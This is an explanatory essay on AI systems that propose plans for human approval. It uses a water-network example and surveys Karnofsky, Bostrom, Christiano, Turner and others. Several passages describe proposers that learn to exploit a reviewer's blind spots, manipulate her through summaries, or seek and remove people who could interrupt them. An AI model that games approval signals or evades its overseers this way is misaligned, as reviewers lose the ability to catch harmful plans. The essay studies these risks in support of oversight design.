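# AI systems that propose actions for human approval, and the limits of the human reviewer

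## What it means for an AI to propose and a person to approve

One way to keep a capable AI system under control is to separate planning from acting. The system, called the *proposer*, searches for plans, and a person, called the *reviewer*, approves or rejects them. Writers on AI safety were already arguing over the idea in 2012, and a weak form of it is now everyday practice, for instance when a coding assistant asks for permission before it runs a command.

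This arrangement is attractive because an AI may find plans no person would have thought of, but it needs a person's approval before any plan is carried out. That approval is only as good as the time and judgement that go into it. The AI can produce more plans than anyone can read, including some that nobody can assess. If developers use the reviewer's verdicts to select plans or train the AI, they favour plans that look acceptable, whether or not they are.

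### The loop

The arrangement works as a loop:

1. The proposer generates candidate plans, anywhere from a handful to many thousands.
2. A selection step discards most of them. It may rank them by cost, by the output of a second AI system, or by a prediction of what the reviewer will approve.
3. The system shows the reviewer what is left, with some account of what each plan does and what should follow from it.
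4. The reviewer approves, rejects or asks for changes.
5. The system, or the reviewer's own staff, carries out the approved plan.
6. Developers may then use the verdict to adjust the proposer, so that tomorrow's candidates differ from today's.

In an invented example, an AI system plans the operation of a city's water network. Pumps lift treated water into storage tanks, mostly at night when electricity is cheap, and gravity carries it from the tanks to the streets during the day. Every evening the system generates 10,000 possible plans for the next day. Each plan sets which pumps run at which hours, how full to keep each tank, and which valves to open. The system tests each plan in a computer model of the network, discards those that let the pressure fall too low anywhere, and shows the duty engineer the cheapest remaining plan with a page of charts. If she approves it, the control system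 carries it out, and if she rejects it, yesterday's plan runs again.

The engineer in this example reviews only one of 10,000 plans. The selection step has already rejected the other 9,999, using criteria that someone wrote months earlier, and she sees the remaining plan only through charts that the system draws. A *false approval* occurs when she approves a plan that she would have rejected had she understood its consequences.

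The sixth step is optional and need not involve retraining. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool in which an agent submits an email draft or a plan to a browser page, waits for the user, and stores her edits and reasons as preferences for later sessions.

### From tool AI to open agencies

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gives the plainest early statement of the idea. Karnofsky was explaining why GiveWell, a charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to work out safe goals for a future superintelligent agent. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, and his example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

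In Karnofsky's account, a "tool" and an "agent" both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky granted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user, because its instructions don't tell it to maximise anything through what it displays.

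Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, replied within months that "show the plan" hides most of the difficulty. No planner can examine every possible action, so the plans it finds depend on its shortcuts as well as its goal. Somebody then has to explain the result, and the true explanation for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner offered a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human could confirm unaided that the protein would fold as promised. (Software now predicts such folds well, but a reviewer who relies on it is trusting a second program.) If the designers then require plans to be understandable, they have to define this as some state of the user's mind, and the planner will search for displays that produce that state.

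*Tools versus agents* imagines such a search producing a plan to lobotomise everyone, with the summary "cure all humans". It argues that any standard for summaries based on people's reactions would be open to misleading summaries like this one, and that an "objective" standard will suppress whatever its designers forgot to include.

Karnofsky's argument seems sound for Google Maps and other systems whose developers do not tune the display according to how users respond. It does not apply to systems that are tuned this way, including today's language models, which developers train on people's ratings. Yudkowsky left open the central question of what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion. He wrote that he had tried to answer it precisely and had not made much progress.

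In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four types of AI system. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* pursues broad, long-range objectives without waiting for orders, and a *tool* is software not designed to pursue goals. The closest match to the loop above is what Bostrom called a genie-with-a-preview, which predicts the salient outcomes of a command and asks for confirmation before acting. He noted that a designer could give a sovereign a preview too, and warned that whether and how to use previews was less obvious than it looked.

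Bostrom doubted that a human go-between changes much by itself. If a powerful search produces a radically unintended solution and a person carries it out, the result is the same as if the machine had acted. He also saw a danger in the search itself. A sophisticated program has to plan how to look for a solution, and that plan might begin with acquiring more computers or removing people who could interrupt it. A reviewer who sees only the finished solution would have no chance to veto the search plan.

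In 2023 Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, recast the idea for language models. These models produce many different outputs on request, and users discard most of them. Drexler modelled an "open agency" on this pattern. In an open agency, some models generate a range of plans, others criticise and compare them, and still others carry out the chosen actions in small steps, within budgets and schedules. Independent monitors report back so that the plan can change. Drexler contrasted this with a "unitary agent", which combines goal, plan and action in one opaque process. Very capable models could fill any or all of the roles in an open agency.

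For the water network, this would mean one model drafting schedules, a second looking for pressure failures, a third estimating the effect on water quality, and the engineer choosing a schedule after seeing their findings. Drexler writes that critics "help select" proposals and that people keep "opportunities for oversight", but he does not set out human approval as a step or say how many plans a person would face. His rule of thumb that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection is sensible, but it does not catch a bad plan with a good explanation. davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* used the same label for a draft design that his Safeguarded AI programme has since largely replaced.

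### Why a veto was expected to give safety

The main hope was that people could recognise a bad plan even when they could not specify a good one. The engineer cannot list everything she wants from the network. She wants adequate pressure and low cost, but also no burst mains, no stale water at the end of long pipes, and no roadworks outside the hospital, and she could always add more. A system that works from an incomplete list will propose some bad plans, but the gaps do little harm if she can spot those plans and reject them.

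Karnofsky argued for tools on similar grounds. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome from an all-powerful agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked its goal and found it safe. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way. A tool gives people something to inspect and test before they commit.

A person can use a stop button only after the machine has started. Bostrom argued that a "stop" or "undo" command helps only with benign failures, because the genie will disregard it if carrying out the earlier command has become its final goal. With a veto, nothing happens unless the person approves. The person can also give more than a yes or no. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists as one advantage of a genie that it can question the user before and during a task, provided that it correctly identifies the ambiguous situations.

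All this assumes that no action can bypass the reviewer and that doing nothing is tolerable. If the engineer refuses a plan on an ordinary evening, the utility runs yesterday's plan and uses some extra electricity. When a trunk main has burst, running yesterday's plan could empty a tank that supplies half the city, so her power to refuse is worth much less. The arrangement also assumes that she can tell a good plan from a bad one in the time she has.

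### Too little time and too little understanding

Suppose the utility stops planning once a day and lets the system propose a revised plan every five minutes as demand shifts. The engineer now receives 96 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, checking them all would take 32 hours. Even if she is well qualified to judge every proposal, she has time to check only 24 properly. She can skim, approve the rest unread, or leave the network on an outdated plan.

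Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, described human approval as a bottleneck. A system that does a day's work and then reports would take little effort to oversee, but one whose overseer had to understand each decision about its internal resources could become very slow. She added that even a modest oversight burden might leave well-supervised systems unable to compete with autonomous ones. Yudkowsky had earlier made a related point, that existing software such as a car's stability control or a high-frequency trading program acts without human approval because human advice is too burdensome to obtain or contributes too little. Drexler accepts part of this. He thinks single agents may do well at narrow jobs with fast decision cycles, such as driving, and reserves the open agency for projects like building a factory.

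An engineer who receives only one plan a day, and has a whole week to study it, can still miss a harmful side effect. Suppose the plan saves money by letting one tank run low overnight and filling another early, which makes the water in an old iron main flow backwards for three hours. Pressure stays within limits everywhere, but the reversed flow stirs up rust and sediment that have settled in the main over the years, and by breakfast several thousand homes have brown water. The computer model does not represent sediment, and the charts show only pressure, tank levels and cost. A week of studying them will not help the engineer unless she already knows to ask which way the water runs in that pipe.

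A search process doesn't need great intelligence to produce a design that experts misjudge. Bostrom recounts an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor that such a circuit normally needs. The researchers at first concluded that the winning design "should not work", even though they could handle and test it. It did produce a signal, but only by amplifying signals from nearby computers, which it picked up by using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. Presumably it would have stopped producing a signal if somebody had moved the computers away, and a test on the same bench would not have revealed this.

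A better preview does not clearly solve this. Grace considered a genie that tries hard to help but has misunderstood its user's values. The genie can't describe the whole future in a short conversation, so it has to leave almost everything out. It will mention a detail that would appal the user only if it suspects the detail might matter. If it were sure the user would object, it would presumably have dropped the plan already. So the preview helps when the machine has picked out the right feature but is unsure whether the user would object to it. It would not help with the brown water, because nothing in the system represents sediment.

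A rough way to tell the two limits apart is to ask whether the engineer's verdict would improve if she had far more hours but the same knowledge and instruments. If it would, she lacks time, and the utility can hire more engineers or submit fewer plans. If it wouldn't, she lacks understanding, and extra hours or extra colleagues with the same training will mostly lead to mistakes made with more confidence. The boundary is not sharp. A team might work out the sediment problem in six months, and whether to call that a shortage of time is partly a matter of taste, though the choice makes no difference for a plan that has to run tomorrow.

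### Training on verdicts, and influence over the reviewer

Both limits would apply even if the machine proposing the plans had never received any of the engineer's verdicts. A different problem arises when her verdicts shape what the machine produces, and explaining how this happens requires a few terms from machine learning.

*Optimisation* means searching for the option that scores highest on some measure. The water system optimises when it picks the cheapest of its 10,000 plans, using costs calculated by a model that may contain errors. *Reinforcement learning* optimises the proposer's own behaviour. The system tries something and receives a number called a reward, and a training program adjusts the system's internal settings to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. After many rounds, the system behaves differently even when nobody is scoring it.

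People cannot score millions of attempts by hand. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human judgements, often choices between two outputs, and train a second system, called a *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model gives any new output a score that estimates how much people would like it, and reinforcement learning uses those scores in place of live human judgement. This procedure, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, is a standard way to train AI assistants.

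In a propose-and-approve loop, the *approval signal* is the reviewer's verdict or rating, or a model's prediction of it, when developers use it to select plans or train the proposer. The *selection pressure* is how strongly the search or training favours plans with a high signal. Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents are built around this signal, choosing the action their overseer would rate highest. A utility can also run the loop without an approval signal, by letting the engineer veto plans but never feeding her vetoes back into the search or training.

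Suppose the utility does use the engineer's approvals to train the system for a year. Like most people, she is a little quicker to approve when the summary opens with a large saving, and a little less careful at the end of a shift. Training reinforces whatever came before an approval, so by the end of the year the plans may arrive shortly before her shift ends, with the saving in the first line and the awkward valve operations on page four. This can happen without anyone programming it and without the system intending to fool her.

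Bostrom worried about an extreme case, a superintelligent oracle with its own agenda that might need only a few well-chosen messages to make its users do what it wants. A small change in how a system ranks plans can also lead towards manipulation. Eli, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, sketched a planning system that would generate hundreds to millions of plans and rank them by how much the user would like them. He noted that he had almost written "how likely the human is to approve them", but then realized this would invite plans that deceive or manipulate the user.

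An engineer who is short of time or knowledge will miss some bad plans, and which ones she misses depends on her and on the network. If the proposer influences her, her mistakes will be concentrated among the plans that its training has favoured. More time will then help her less than it should, because the material she reads also comes from the proposer. The proposer can even shape new charts meant to help her understand.

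## Choosing what the proposer is optimised for

Developers of a propose-and-approve system must choose what its search and training favour, and that choice largely determines which bad plans reach the reviewer. A water utility could have its system look for cheap plans or for plans that the duty engineer will like. She can veto plans in either case, but her veto protects the city less well when the system looks for plans she will like.

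*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR AI, discusses "helpers", AI systems that supervise or check a main system. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit a weakness in its helper if the helper's output is the signal that training maximises than if training pursues a goal largely independent of that output. Computing power also matters, because finding an exploit takes work. The argument doesn't depend on the helper being a machine, so it should also apply to a human reviewer, such as an engineer reading a page of charts.

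### Four designs for the same water network

Suppose all 10,000 of tonight's plans keep the pressure within limits, but 200 of them would cause brown water, which doesn't show up on the engineer's charts.

With plain *sampling*, the system draws one plan at random and submits it. The chance of brown water is 2%, because a plan falls into her blind spot only by chance. But a random plan will seldom be much better than yesterday's. Sampling without regard to approval is also harder than it sounds, because even the first draft from a language model trained on people's ratings will lean towards what people tend to approve.

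In *goal search with a veto*, the system submits the cheapest plan. Running water backwards through the iron main saves electricity, so harmful plans are concentrated among the cheapest. If 60 of the 100 cheapest plans are harmful and each of the 100 is equally likely to turn out cheapest, the chance of brown water rises from 2% to 60%. The engineer now sees far more bad plans, but the search doesn't select them for their ability to get past her. If a plan empties a tank, the chart still shows the tank empty, and she will reject the plan.

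*Approval search* ranks the plans by a prediction of her verdict. An empty tank now counts against a plan but brown water does not, so a plan does best if its drawbacks are ones her charts don't show. If the prediction favours a plan she would reject, her live veto catches the mistake. If the prediction correctly expects her to approve a plan but she is wrong about it, the veto adds nothing, because the search has already selected for her approval. If the utility saves time by letting the prediction replace her, it also loses protection against the first kind of error.

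*Training on past verdicts* builds the same selection for approval into the proposer. After a year of this training, the system may need to generate only one plan. This is harder to audit than an approval search, where a suspicious colleague can compare the winning plan with the 9,999 it beat and ask why the cheap, dull ones lost. The trained system may no longer generate the plans that would make this comparison useful.

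### How a veto becomes a training signal

Goal search with a veto seems a reasonable compromise only if the system drops the plans that the reviewer rejects. But a reviewer who rejects a plan usually wants a better one. Suppose the engineer turns down tonight's plan because the eastern tank would be almost empty at five in the morning. The system adds a minimum level for that tank and searches again. The new plan meets that minimum but still reverses the flow in the iron main, because she didn't object to that. She may object to a valve operation next, and then to the cost. By the fourth version, any faults left in the plan are ones she can't notice.

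Each step was sensible, and the fourth version may well be better than the first. But the loop as a whole has slowly searched for a plan that the reviewer approves, using her judgments as the score, even though nobody programmed it to optimise for approval.

Repeated attempts can also get a bad plan approved even when the revisions don't improve it. Suppose the reviewer rejects a certain kind of bad plan 80% of the time, and the system keeps resubmitting it with the charts in a different order. If her verdicts were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, after three attempts and 89% after ten. Real verdicts aren't independent, because she might recognise the plan and become suspicious, or get tired of it and give in.

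If the system also carries the reviewer's reasons over to the following evening, it is effectively being trained on her verdicts. The review tool AgentClick is designed to work this way. For email drafts the benefit probably outweighs the danger, since the user can read the whole email. A water utility could instead send her objections to the staff who maintain the cost model, who can check whether the model leaves something out and correct the goal itself. The utility could also limit the number of resubmissions, or show a second engineer the rejected versions beside the final one.

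### Is a system that only outputs a plan trying to persuade anyone?

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its user. Two LessWrong contributors argued over a similar claim. One held that separating planning from execution cannot make a superintelligence safe, because displaying a plan is already an action that affects the world, and the people who read the plan become part of how it is carried out. The other replied that displaying a plan may technically be an action, but a system that searches a large space quickly might never evaluate the effects of the display. He gave the example of asking a newly built planner for a plan that would produce many paperclips. In his view, the planner would not in any meaningful sense be looking for plans that lead to many paperclips *if shown to humans*.

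The first contributor agreed that the difference would exist in a new system but expected it to last only very briefly, because people would discourage plans they disliked and the planner's output would drift towards whatever works when people see it. The second asked what would change after the first day, and thought it anthropomorphic to assume that a search system has a built-in aim and steers its user towards it.

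For example, suppose plan A would save the utility £400 and the engineer has a 50% chance of approving it, while plan B would save £300 and she has a 90% chance of approving it. A search that scores each plan as though it were certain to run picks A. If it instead scores the expected saving after submission, counting a rejected plan as saving nothing, A scores £200 and B scores £270, so it picks B.

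If the search can vary only the pumps, this just avoids wasted proposals. But if it can also vary the summary, it will find that a reworded summary raises plan A's chance of approval to 95% and the plan's score to £380, whether the new wording is clearer or misleading. The search is then in effect persuading the engineer, although nobody gave it that goal, because the outcome it is scored on includes her response.

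The claim that the planner isn't trying to persuade therefore holds if neither its score nor its training depends on how the reviewer reacts. The first contributor was right that most developers do retrain, or at least revise and resubmit, but wrong if he meant that this must happen. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mentions another risk besides the training signal. A system with *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as the fact that someone is checking it, may be more likely to exploit the checker. If such a system has acquired aims of its own, it would still have a reason to influence the engineer even if her verdicts were kept out of its score.

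### Christiano's Arthur and Hugh

In the 2010s Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, proposed building an agent around approval, so far treated here as a harmful influence on search. He called the agent Arthur and its human overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating *r*(*a*) that Hugh would give each available action *a* if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[*r*(*a*)].

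Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur acts on a prediction of Hugh's rating. In a later version meant for real code, the system carries out most of its actions but occasionally sends one to a human operator instead. The operator scores it between −1 and 1, with help from other AI systems that look for faults. Training pushes the system towards actions that would score well if the operator reviewed them. This is looser than the engineer's veto, since most actions happen before any person has seen them, though a utility could add a veto.

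Christiano acknowledged that Arthur's decisions can't be better than the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities allows, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. In chess, a strong agent should play the winning move even when it is a sacrifice whose point Hugh can't see, but Arthur plays the move Hugh would rate highest. If Hugh is a club player, Arthur will play like a club player who has had hours to think about every move, however strong it could otherwise have been.

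Christiano thought this would still capture the benefits in most situations, and that approval of an action is much easier to define than a good outcome. Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows to rate an action, whereas rating outcomes would require him to judge entire possible futures. Christiano gives the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If Hugh has all of Arthur's evidence and at least as much time to think, he can rate Arthur's choice without finding out where the diamond is. His rating will favour the box that is more likely to hold it, which is the best choice Arthur could make anyway. Hugh can also use AI assistants, so the lesser ability may rise over time.

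The way Hugh rates actions affects which risks Arthur takes. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across and accepts a 1% risk of a fatal fall. If Hugh instead gave 0.995 to a needless detour, Arthur would take the detour. An engineer who clicks "approve" or "reject" without saying how bad the rejected plan was is also giving only 1s and 0s.

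#### Does the design fail gracefully?

Christiano argued that small mistakes in building such an agent would do little harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur becomes half-hearted. It does not pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values with full force, as a system with a slightly wrong goal might, and it has no reason to hide the problem from him. If Arthur is much cleverer than Hugh expected, the extra cleverness goes to waste, an annoying problem that people can correct by trial and error.

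He later described the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, where the right one sits in a huge crater of interpretations that are good enough. A system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that they won't approve of being killed. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating him, and the user can then correct its remaining mistakes.

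Yudkowsky objected to this optimism about robustness. As Christiano reported the objection, a machine that predicts human approval might learn a generalisation such as "people approve of actions that maximise expected utility", but with a slightly wrong notion of utility. It could then predict that people would approve of an irreversible action, even one that kills its users, because that action scored best under the wrong notion. Christiano was not persuaded. He argued that a human would find this prediction comically bad, so whether the objection holds depends on how hard it is for a machine to detect the error too. He acknowledged that the prediction might look so obviously bad only because humans are good at predicting humans.

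Another researcher, Ryan Carey, suggested that whether the crater would protect people depends on how Arthur searches for actions. If Arthur draws its actions from roughly the range of things a person might do, an action close to a good one will probably be good too. If it optimises over everything it could possibly do, it will leave that range and find the strange cases in which the prediction is badly wrong. This seems right, and it applies to the apathetic Hugh too. When Arthur considers ten ordinary plans, Hugh's superficial review leads it to a mediocre one, but when it searches through millions, it will find the plan that best exploits his habit of reading only the first line.

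#### Approval of each internal step

Christiano saw that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent that maximises his approval might find and take those actions. He distinguished this kind of agent from one that is approval-directed internally. Arthur also makes decisions while it thinks, such as which calculation to run next or which group of plans to examine, and Hugh could rate these decisions as well. He would not approve of a calculation whose purpose was to find gaps in his own judgement, so an internally approval-directed Arthur would not run it, even if it would lead to an action he rated more highly.

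A computer can't base every step of its computation on whether Hugh would approve. To work out whether he would approve of moving a number from one part of memory to another, it has to move numbers around in memory. Christiano accepted that the lowest-level steps have to follow fixed code or simple rules of thumb that people choose because they tend to produce approved behaviour.

A more awkward problem is that the usual training methods adjust a system according to its outward behaviour, and so push its internal steps towards whatever produces a high final rating. Christiano listed how to let feedback reach those steps as an open research question. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects related doubts. One is that the proposal gives no mathematical rule to replace picking the highest score, so the agent may still be an ordinary maximiser.

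### Judging plans by the reviewer's present opinion

Christiano's route to building approval-directed agents was *iterated amplification*, in which a person uses one generation of AI assistants to help supervise the training of the next. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) tries to preserve the idea of these agents without relying on that method. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks that iterated amplification would not work very well, but that the intuition behind approval-directed agents might still have some merit.

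Byrnes takes his explanation from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent set up to maximise the output of a scoring program can get a high score by rewriting the program. The remedy is to score every plan with the *current* program, including plans to rewrite it. Such a plan usually gets a low score, because it would probably produce little of what the current program measures. Demski proposed the same remedy for human approval. An agent that maximises a person's eventual evaluation will manipulate the person. If the person's current opinion determines the score instead, a plan to brainwash them scores badly, because they have not yet been brainwashed and object to the plan.

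In the water network, a year-long plan might include training the engineer to skip page four. She would be content at the end of the year, but she would refuse if someone described the whole plan to her today. The remedy works only if today's engineer, or whatever stands in for her, recognises the manipulation in the description, so a plan that hides it would still pass.

Demski raised two difficulties, which Byrnes sets out at length. The first is that a real person can't do the judging, because even one human going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, and a useful AI system might need billions or trillions of evaluations. Developers would need a learned stand-in for the person, and it is unclear what happens when the two disagree. The second is that the stand-in may not know enough to judge. If the system is inventing nanotechnology and must decide whether to explore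 some exotic physical effect, a faithful imitation of its supervisor will have no idea what the effect is. This is Christiano's lesser-ability limit again, now affecting every step of the system's thinking.

Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that a mind can work in roughly this way, though he does not claim to solve either problem. Someone who admires an honest friend, and takes pride in being honest himself, would love to have the friend's approval but doesn't want to get it by trickery, because the friend he imagines is appalled by the trick now, even if it might impress the real friend later. Byrnes admits that such a person may go ahead anyway if other motives are stronger. A commenter also pointed out that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, nothing brings it back. The engineer's live veto provides outside correction, but only for the faults she can see.

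### Turner's argument against optimising for a grader

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that many proposals of this type, including approval-directed agents with a rich choice of actions, aim at the wrong target. He described an *actor* that proposes plans and a *grader* that evaluates them, for instance by estimating how many diamonds each plan will produce. If training succeeds completely, the actor pursues high evaluations from the grader. Its designers wanted diamonds, but the actor pursues diamonds only as a way of getting a good evaluation.

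The two systems differ in how they treat plans that fool the grader. Any realistic grader will rate some plans highly even though they produce no diamonds. A system that values diamonds has a reason to avoid these plans because following them would be a mistake, while the actor has a reason to look for them because it succeeds whenever the grader rates its plan highly. As the actor becomes more capable, it gets better at finding such plans. Turner concluded that the design sets two parts of one system against each other, with the actor trying to trick the grader and the grader trying not to be tricked.

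He illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version the boy comes to value hard work and good behaviour, and in the other he wants only to choose plans that his mental model of his mother would rate highly. At first both boys study. Then the second boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans which keep him near the teacher score slightly higher. After becoming vastly more intelligent, he discovers that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head by 63 degrees makes his model of her return a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first boy has no reason to look for such plans, because he isn't trying to raise that score.

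Turner calls an actor a "grader-optimiser" only when the grader's output is the main or only quantity it optimises. Somebody who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun doesn't qualify. Turner also didn't object to using a grader during training. So the argument applies directly to approval search. It applies to training on past verdicts only if the trained proposer ends up pursuing approval itself, and training might produce some other aim.

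Turner doubted that building a better grader would solve the problem. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. These percentages are personal judgements, not based on experiments. A grader for a simple goal, such as diamonds, seems about as hard to secure as one for human values, which suggested to him that the trouble lies in the design.

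### Whether the alternative is any safer

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, accepted the danger but asked what Turner would build instead. He argued that any system capable enough to be useful will choose plans that have been strongly selected. If the grader doesn't select them, the system does so according to its own values, and someone has to give it the correct ones. The mother might get a boy who almost values the right thing. For example, he might value doing challenging work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

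Shah described how this could happen with diamonds. During training, the system holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and a supervisor who doesn't notice rewards it. The system now has a motive to produce pictures of diamonds. Turner replied that values needn't be perfect. People love their mothers without an exact definition of love, and an AI that lost one of its many diamond-related habits might just stop looking for diamonds in some situations. Shah answered that he was worried about a habit aimed at the wrong thing, such as pretty transparent rocks, steering a very capable system, rather than about a missing habit.

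Another commenter tried to separate deciding how the system should think from getting it to think that way. Developers can fail at the second task under either design, but the conflict between actor and grader arises only under the design Turner criticises. Shah didn't accept that two problems must be worse than one, because the size of each matters. Turner has a fair point about a finished system that searches for high evaluations, but it doesn't show that his alternative is easier to build. A utility that wanted a proposer that "really cares" about clean water would still have to train it on somebody's judgement of clean water, and the brown-water plan would fool that person too.

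Turner had also observed that sensible agents don't score every possible plan. He considers at most three in a typical planning session, and he thought most of the work lay in coming up with them. Shah replied that considering only a few plans doesn't make an agent safe, because the plans are not random and their safety depends on what produced them. Three water plans from a system that imitates the utility's past schedules are about as safe as those schedules, whereas three plans from a system trained on approvals for a year have been shaped by a year of optimisation for approval.

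Shah was more hopeful than Turner about graders, because a grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its errors, and it can see much more than a finished plan. A grader that sees only the plan "make this DNA sequence and release it in a pond" is easy to trick. It can judge the plan better if it also sees the reasoning behind it, or even the actor's entire training history. The system should therefore show the engineer why it chose to run the iron main backwards, since one page of charts is a weak basis for approval. The reasoning she sees may still be incomplete, which is a separate problem.

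Christiano read Turner as saying that people shouldn't build systems that search for high-scoring plans. He replied that this might be acceptable if planning turned out not to be useful, or if everybody could be persuaded to avoid it. Otherwise, he argued, somebody has to work out how to get the benefits of planning without the danger. He also thought Turner had blurred two kinds of grader. One is out in the world, where the actor's actions can affect it. The other scores plans inside the agent, and a plan could fool it without involving any dangerous action. Turner said that he meant the second kind and had nothing against planning as such. He still expected an internal grader to be much easier to fool about the real world than about a video game, because many more things can happen in the real world, including things that play on the grader's fears and desires.

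Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, doubted that avoiding a grader would remove the problem. Humans don't score every possible plan either, and they still get scammed and talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. He added that charitable funders constantly review proposals from applicants who want their approval, and nobody concludes that grant-making is doomed. The funders know that some proposals exploit their weaknesses, so they try to make their evaluation harder to fool. Turner agreed that they should, because the world is already full of such applicants, but said that nobody designing a system from scratch should add more of them. The engineer's employer is designing such a system, and it can decide whether its software is rewarded for exploiting her blind spots, even though it can't choose what they are.

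## How much search to allow before the reviewer sees a plan

The water system could generate ten, 10,000 or ten million plans before it submits one. A longer search finds better plans, but also more plans that the engineer will misjudge. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of mistakes she makes, and basic probability theory explains why.

*Best-of-n* is the simplest kind of search to analyse. The system generates n candidate plans, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The candidates come from the *base distribution*, the range of plans the system produces before any selection for approval. Suppose the score is an approval signal, the saving in pounds that the engineer would credit to a plan after reading her page of charts.

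### Why the winning plan disappoints

The score is S = V + E, where V is what the plan would really save compared with an average plan, and E is the engineer's error. Suppose V and E are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of £100. She is then as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it.

This doesn't hold for the winning plan, because a high score usually reflects both a good plan and an error in its favour. Since V and E have identical distributions, each accounts on average for half of any given score, so a plan she scores at £400 can be expected to save £200. If their variances differ, the average share of the score that comes from V is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

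The scores have a standard deviation of about £141, and the best of 100 draws from a normal curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 plans therefore scores about £355 and saves £177. The best of 1,000 scores £458 and saves £229. More search still increases the saving, but it also widens the gap between a plan's score and what it saves.

Smith and Winkler named this effect and studied its size in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst who picks it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. It shrinks more slowly than the paper first reported. In their 2007 correction, the expected disappointment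 is 0.54 rather than 0.22 when the true values are 1.0 apart, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

Their remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods, in this case by halving every score. The engineer then gets forecasts that are right on average, but the same plan still ranks first. The adjustment changes the ranking only when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose she estimates that an unusual plan will save £300 and a familiar one £200, and her errors on familiar plans have a standard deviation of only £50. After adjustment, the expected savings are £150 for the unusual plan and £160 for the familiar one, so the familiar plan is the better choice. To make this adjustment, the utility has to know which kinds of plan she judges badly.

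### When more search makes the result worse

Now suppose that one plan in 1,000 switches a large pump on and off so often that the motor burns out, for a net loss of £2,000. The charts don't show wear on the motor, and the rapid switching takes advantage of every dip in the price of electricity, so these plans outscore every sound one. If the n candidates include at least one such plan, one of these plans will get the highest score. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

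| Candidates | Score of the best sound plan | What that plan saves | Chance that a motor-burning plan wins | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £0 | 0.1% | −£2 |
| 10 | £218 | £109 | 1.0% | £88 |
| 100 | £355 | £177 | 9.5% | −£30 |
| 1,000 | £458 | £229 | 63% | −£1,180 |
| 10,000 | £545 | £272 | over 99.9% | −£2,000 |

The average result peaks somewhere between 10 and 20 candidates and then falls sharply. If a burnt-out motor cost £20,000, even ten candidates would lose money on average. Someone watching only the scores would miss the turning point, because the scores keep rising.

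This danger doesn't show up when errors follow a bell curve, because very large errors are then almost impossible. Errors have a *heavy tail* when very large ones are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. Suppose the pumps are fine, but a data fault inflates one score in 1,000 by thousands of pounds, by a different amount each time and regardless of what the plan is worth. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten have inflated scores, and the system submits the most inflated one, which amounts to picking a plan at random. The average saving is £160 with 100 candidates, £84 with 1,000 and about zero with 10,000. On average, the longest search leaves the city no better or worse off than if the system had submitted its first idea.

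Search does worse than a random choice only if the errors are correlated with harm, so that the engineer overrates plans because of the same feature that makes them bad. For example, rapid switching both earns the high score and destroys the motor. Approval search tends to produce this kind of error, and Turner's argument about actors and graders concerns the same danger.

The two kinds of error also need different fixes. Scoring each plan a second time, independently, would expose most data faults, because the same fault is unlikely to affect the same plan twice. But a second engineer reading the same charts would also overrate the motor-burning plans.

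### Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for people

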